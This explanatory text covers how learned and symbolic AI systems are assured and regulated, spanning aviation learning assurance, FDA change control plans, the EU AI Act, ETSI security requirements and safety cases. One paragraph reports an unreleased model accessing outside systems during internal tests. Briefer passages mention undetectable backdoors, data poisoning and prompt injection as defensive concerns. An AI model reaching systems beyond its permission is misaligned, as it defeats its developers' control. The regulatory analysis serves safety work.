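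Measuring which code the tests have run also becomes useless. Every neuron takes part in every calculation to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. For example, running the clinic's fitted model on one patient's blood counts uses all three of its numbers. Measuring coverage would expose the suspicious line about record numbers, but it would not reveal a backdoor in a network.

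Tests of a trained network may not apply exactly to the version installed in an aircraft, because developers train it on powerful computers and then install it on a small one that may round numbers differently or use different software. SAE International, the engineering standards body that works with EUROCAE on AI in aviation, wrote its 2021 review *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* to explain why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI.

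### What aviation regulators want instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Developers must provide evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new and slightly altered inputs. The table matches steps in DO-178C with the nearest requirements in EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it.

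| Step in DO-178C | Problem with a network | Nearest requirement from EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Write a requirement for each function | examples replace much of the specification | a defined operating domain and requirements on the data |
| Trace code to requirements | no weight serves a single requirement | records linking each model version to its data and training |
| Measure which code the tests ran | one test runs everything | independent test data and a limit on the error for new data |
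| Test the installed software | the installed network may differ from the trained one | evidence that the transfer did not make it worse |

The operating domain is a precise description of the conditions a system is meant to handle. For the clinic's model, it might be adults taking one drug, with white-cell counts from 0.5 to 15 and platelet counts from 10 to 600. A check against these limits would have detected the laboratory's change of units, because a platelet count of 40,000 is far outside them. It would not have helped the patient with a white-cell count of 2.0 and a platelet count of 250, because the model gets the dose wrong even though both counts are within the limits.

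*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, describes the domain as a substitute for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to the requirement that produced it, but they can check whether the system was operating under conditions they had tested. This is weaker evidence than traceability, and its strength depends on how thoroughly the data cover the domain. If a system has five inputs and developers divide each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations to cover. With 20 inputs there are 10²⁰, far too many to collect examples of them all. Developers of learned systems therefore face the same growth in combinations as ONCOCIN's rule checkers did.

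EASA also wants developers to put a number on how much worse a model may do on new data. A standard result in learning theory gives one by counting the models that training could have produced. If there are N possible models and n training examples from the same source as the future data, then with 95 percent confidence

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + 3) / 2n).

A network the size of one of the ACAS Xu networks has about 13,000 weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, N is 2 to the power of 416,000, and ln N is about 288,000. With a million training examples, the formula allows the true error to be 38 percentage points higher than the training error, which is too wide a margin for approving an aircraft. Reducing that limit to one point would take about 1.4 billion examples.

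Testing the finished network on a million separate examples works much better. With only one model to consider, ln N is zero and the gap falls to about 0.12 points. Researchers have tighter formulas for some networks, but Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine theory with extensive testing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without saying how to meet them.

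Any such figure applies only while conditions stay the same, so EASA also wants monitoring after approval. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and cyberattacks.

### How far the aviation rules have got

None of the new European requirements is binding yet. In autumn 2026 the main documents stood as follows:

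| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, second issue | published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed third issue | released in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE | draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA's first rule proposal on AI in aviation covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves knowledge-based systems for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on this proposal. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

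ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee has been working on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now gives the end of the year. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation, and only up to level C. It also excludes information security, which another group is studying, so an engineer could follow the whole standard without considering whether someone had poisoned the training data.

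EASA also initially accepts no learned components at levels A or B. These limits seem to be making older methods attractive again. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA observed that some applicants were turning to knowledge-based AI because of aviation's high safety standards. The proposed third issue of the paper, which EASA (2026) describes as completing the planned technical scope, adds guidance on symbolic AI.

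The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Because pilots can ignore the suggestion, the network was only a level D application. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would be enough, including a description of the operating conditions, the training data and test results. The FAA also worries that ED-324 is mostly about how developers build a model and has too little about the finished one. The agency wants measurements of the installed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

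### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

A manufacturer may need to retrain a machine-learning medical device repeatedly, but a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

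According to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their effects. The supplier of the clinic's fitted model might ask to retrain it every six months on data from new patients. The plan would specify which patients to include, how to retrain the model, how to test the new version and what result it must achieve. The supplier could not use the plan to extend the model to a completely different purpose.

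The passing score in a plan must limit unnecessary dose reductions as well as dangerous full doses. Retraining the clinic's model corrected one patient's dose but lowered another's unnecessarily. If only dangerous full doses counted, an update that reduced everyone's dose would pass. The plan should also limit repeated attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the supplier independently tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

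Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA broadened the title of its guidance from machine learning to AI in general, so a manufacturer may also be able to use a plan for some symbolic systems. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that prints its dosing rule is more likely to meet that condition than one that prints only a probability.

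### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to learned systems and some symbolic ones. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text includes logic- and knowledge-based methods that infer from encoded knowledge, but excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules set entirely by people.

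In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this definition, which do not bind the courts. They list early medical expert systems as an example of AI, because such programs draw conclusions about a patient from knowledge encoded by experts. ONCOCIN and MYCIN would presumably qualify. The clinic's three dosing rules probably would not, since the program only compares two numbers with fixed limits. Nobody has defined the exact boundary between the two cases, and a program could come to qualify as its developers add rules that depend on one another.

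The guidelines are also unclear about simple fitted models. They exclude linear and logistic regression when developers use them to speed up or approximate standard optimisation methods. The clinic's model is a logistic regression, but it learns from past cases how to recommend a dose, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside the Act, because the program only carried out a calculation that officials had chosen. Other laws would still apply, as they did in Australia. But the example shows that a definition based on inference is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do.

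### Data, accuracy and security under the Act

The Act places most of its technical duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for assessing job applicants or borrowers, and safety components in products such as medical devices.

Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must examine them for bias and gaps, consider the setting in which people will use the system, and document where the data came from and how they prepared them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. Stating them could have helped with the pneumonia records, in which asthma patients had a low death rate because they received intensive treatment.

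If developers build a system without training a model, such as a rule base, these rules apply only to the data used to test it. Article 10 doesn't require developers to record which experts they interviewed, what those experts disagreed about or how a knowledge engineer chose a threshold. Other parts of the Act require general documentation and risk management, which may fill some of this gap.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum percentage. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs will influence later training. They must also take appropriate measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and tampering with pre-trained components.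 The Act does not require certainty that a system is secure, which would be impossible for backdoors that no efficient test can find.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026, part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aviation follows a separate route, and EASA presents its rule proposal as the way to bring the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law.

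The amendment also removed machinery from the AI Act rules that apply directly. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose emergency brake fails because its software doesn't recognise a person. Without a record of what happened, nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate law on machinery. Manufacturers can use standards for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

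Developers need such standards because engineers can't tell from words like "appropriate" what to measure. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to work out the details. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities will presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The work fell well behind schedule. A first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025, and the Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the duties.

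### A security baseline

ETSI, a third European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 and later turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Many are familiar from ordinary software security, such as controlling access and installing updates. Others deal with training data, prompts and models, including the risks of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The Commission did not ask ETSI to write standards for the AI Act, so following EN 304 223 doesn't automatically satisfy Article 15.

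One requirement is that developers who share model components publish a cryptographic hash of each, a short code calculated from the file. If someone changes even one weight before the file reaches the clinic, its hash will almost certainly differ from the published one. This detects tampering after release, but not a backdoor that a dishonest developer added before calculating the hash.

ETSI also tells developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat their security tests.

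### Arguing that a system is safe

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A safety case usually starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with supporting evidence.

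A checklist for the clinic's fitted model might include whether the developer tested it on separate patients. The model would pass, because it was tested on 200. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why 200 patients are enough to support the claim being made. They aren't enough to show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 will get a dangerous dose, because a model that makes no errors on 200 patients could still have an error rate as high as 1.5 percent. The developer would have to test far more patients, make a weaker claim or add a safeguard, such as a rule that blocks the full dose when the laboratory's own database shows a white-cell count below 0.5.

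A standard such as DO-178C relies on an argument too, but leaves most of it unstated. In 2015 Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, reconstructed the reasoning that connects the standard's requirements to the conclusion that software is fit to fly. Decades of experience with ordinary aircraft software support that reasoning, but nobody has comparable experience with the largest language models.

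AI companies have become interested in safety cases partly because their models can cause harm before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. The company was also tightening network access and permissions. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

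Such a case would differ from one for an oil platform, because engineers can inspect a platform's design before building it, while training may give a model abilities that nobody has measured yet. Early in a training run, developers would have to argue mainly from tests of earlier versions and from the strength of the barriers around the model. They would need to update the argument as the model improved.

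Critics fear that a persuasive safety case will take the place of knowledge about how a system behaves. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

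A very small claimed risk can also be misleading if the argument itself might be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010. Let r be the risk if the argument is sound, q the chance that it is flawed, and s the risk if it is flawed. Then

total risk = (1 − q) × r + q × s.

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the supporting argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 percent. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the claimed figure. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would hardly change that total. The developer would do better to have someone search for flaws in the argument, or to add a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong.

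Defenders reply that no stronger evidence is available for these systems. Proofs cover only small networks or narrow properties, and tests can't rule out rare failures or show how a model will respond to every attack. People will decide whether to train or release a model anyway, so it is better to have their reasons in writing, where a critic can point to the weak step. The Nimrod review partly supports this, because investigators could find the errors in the written safety case, although they did so only after the crash.

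A written safety case is better than an unstated argument, as its defenders say, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected. It also matters who accepts the case. British offshore operators can't start work until the regulator has accepted theirs. If a company accepts its own case, no outsider can stop it from going ahead, and it may have billions of dollars at stake in the decision.
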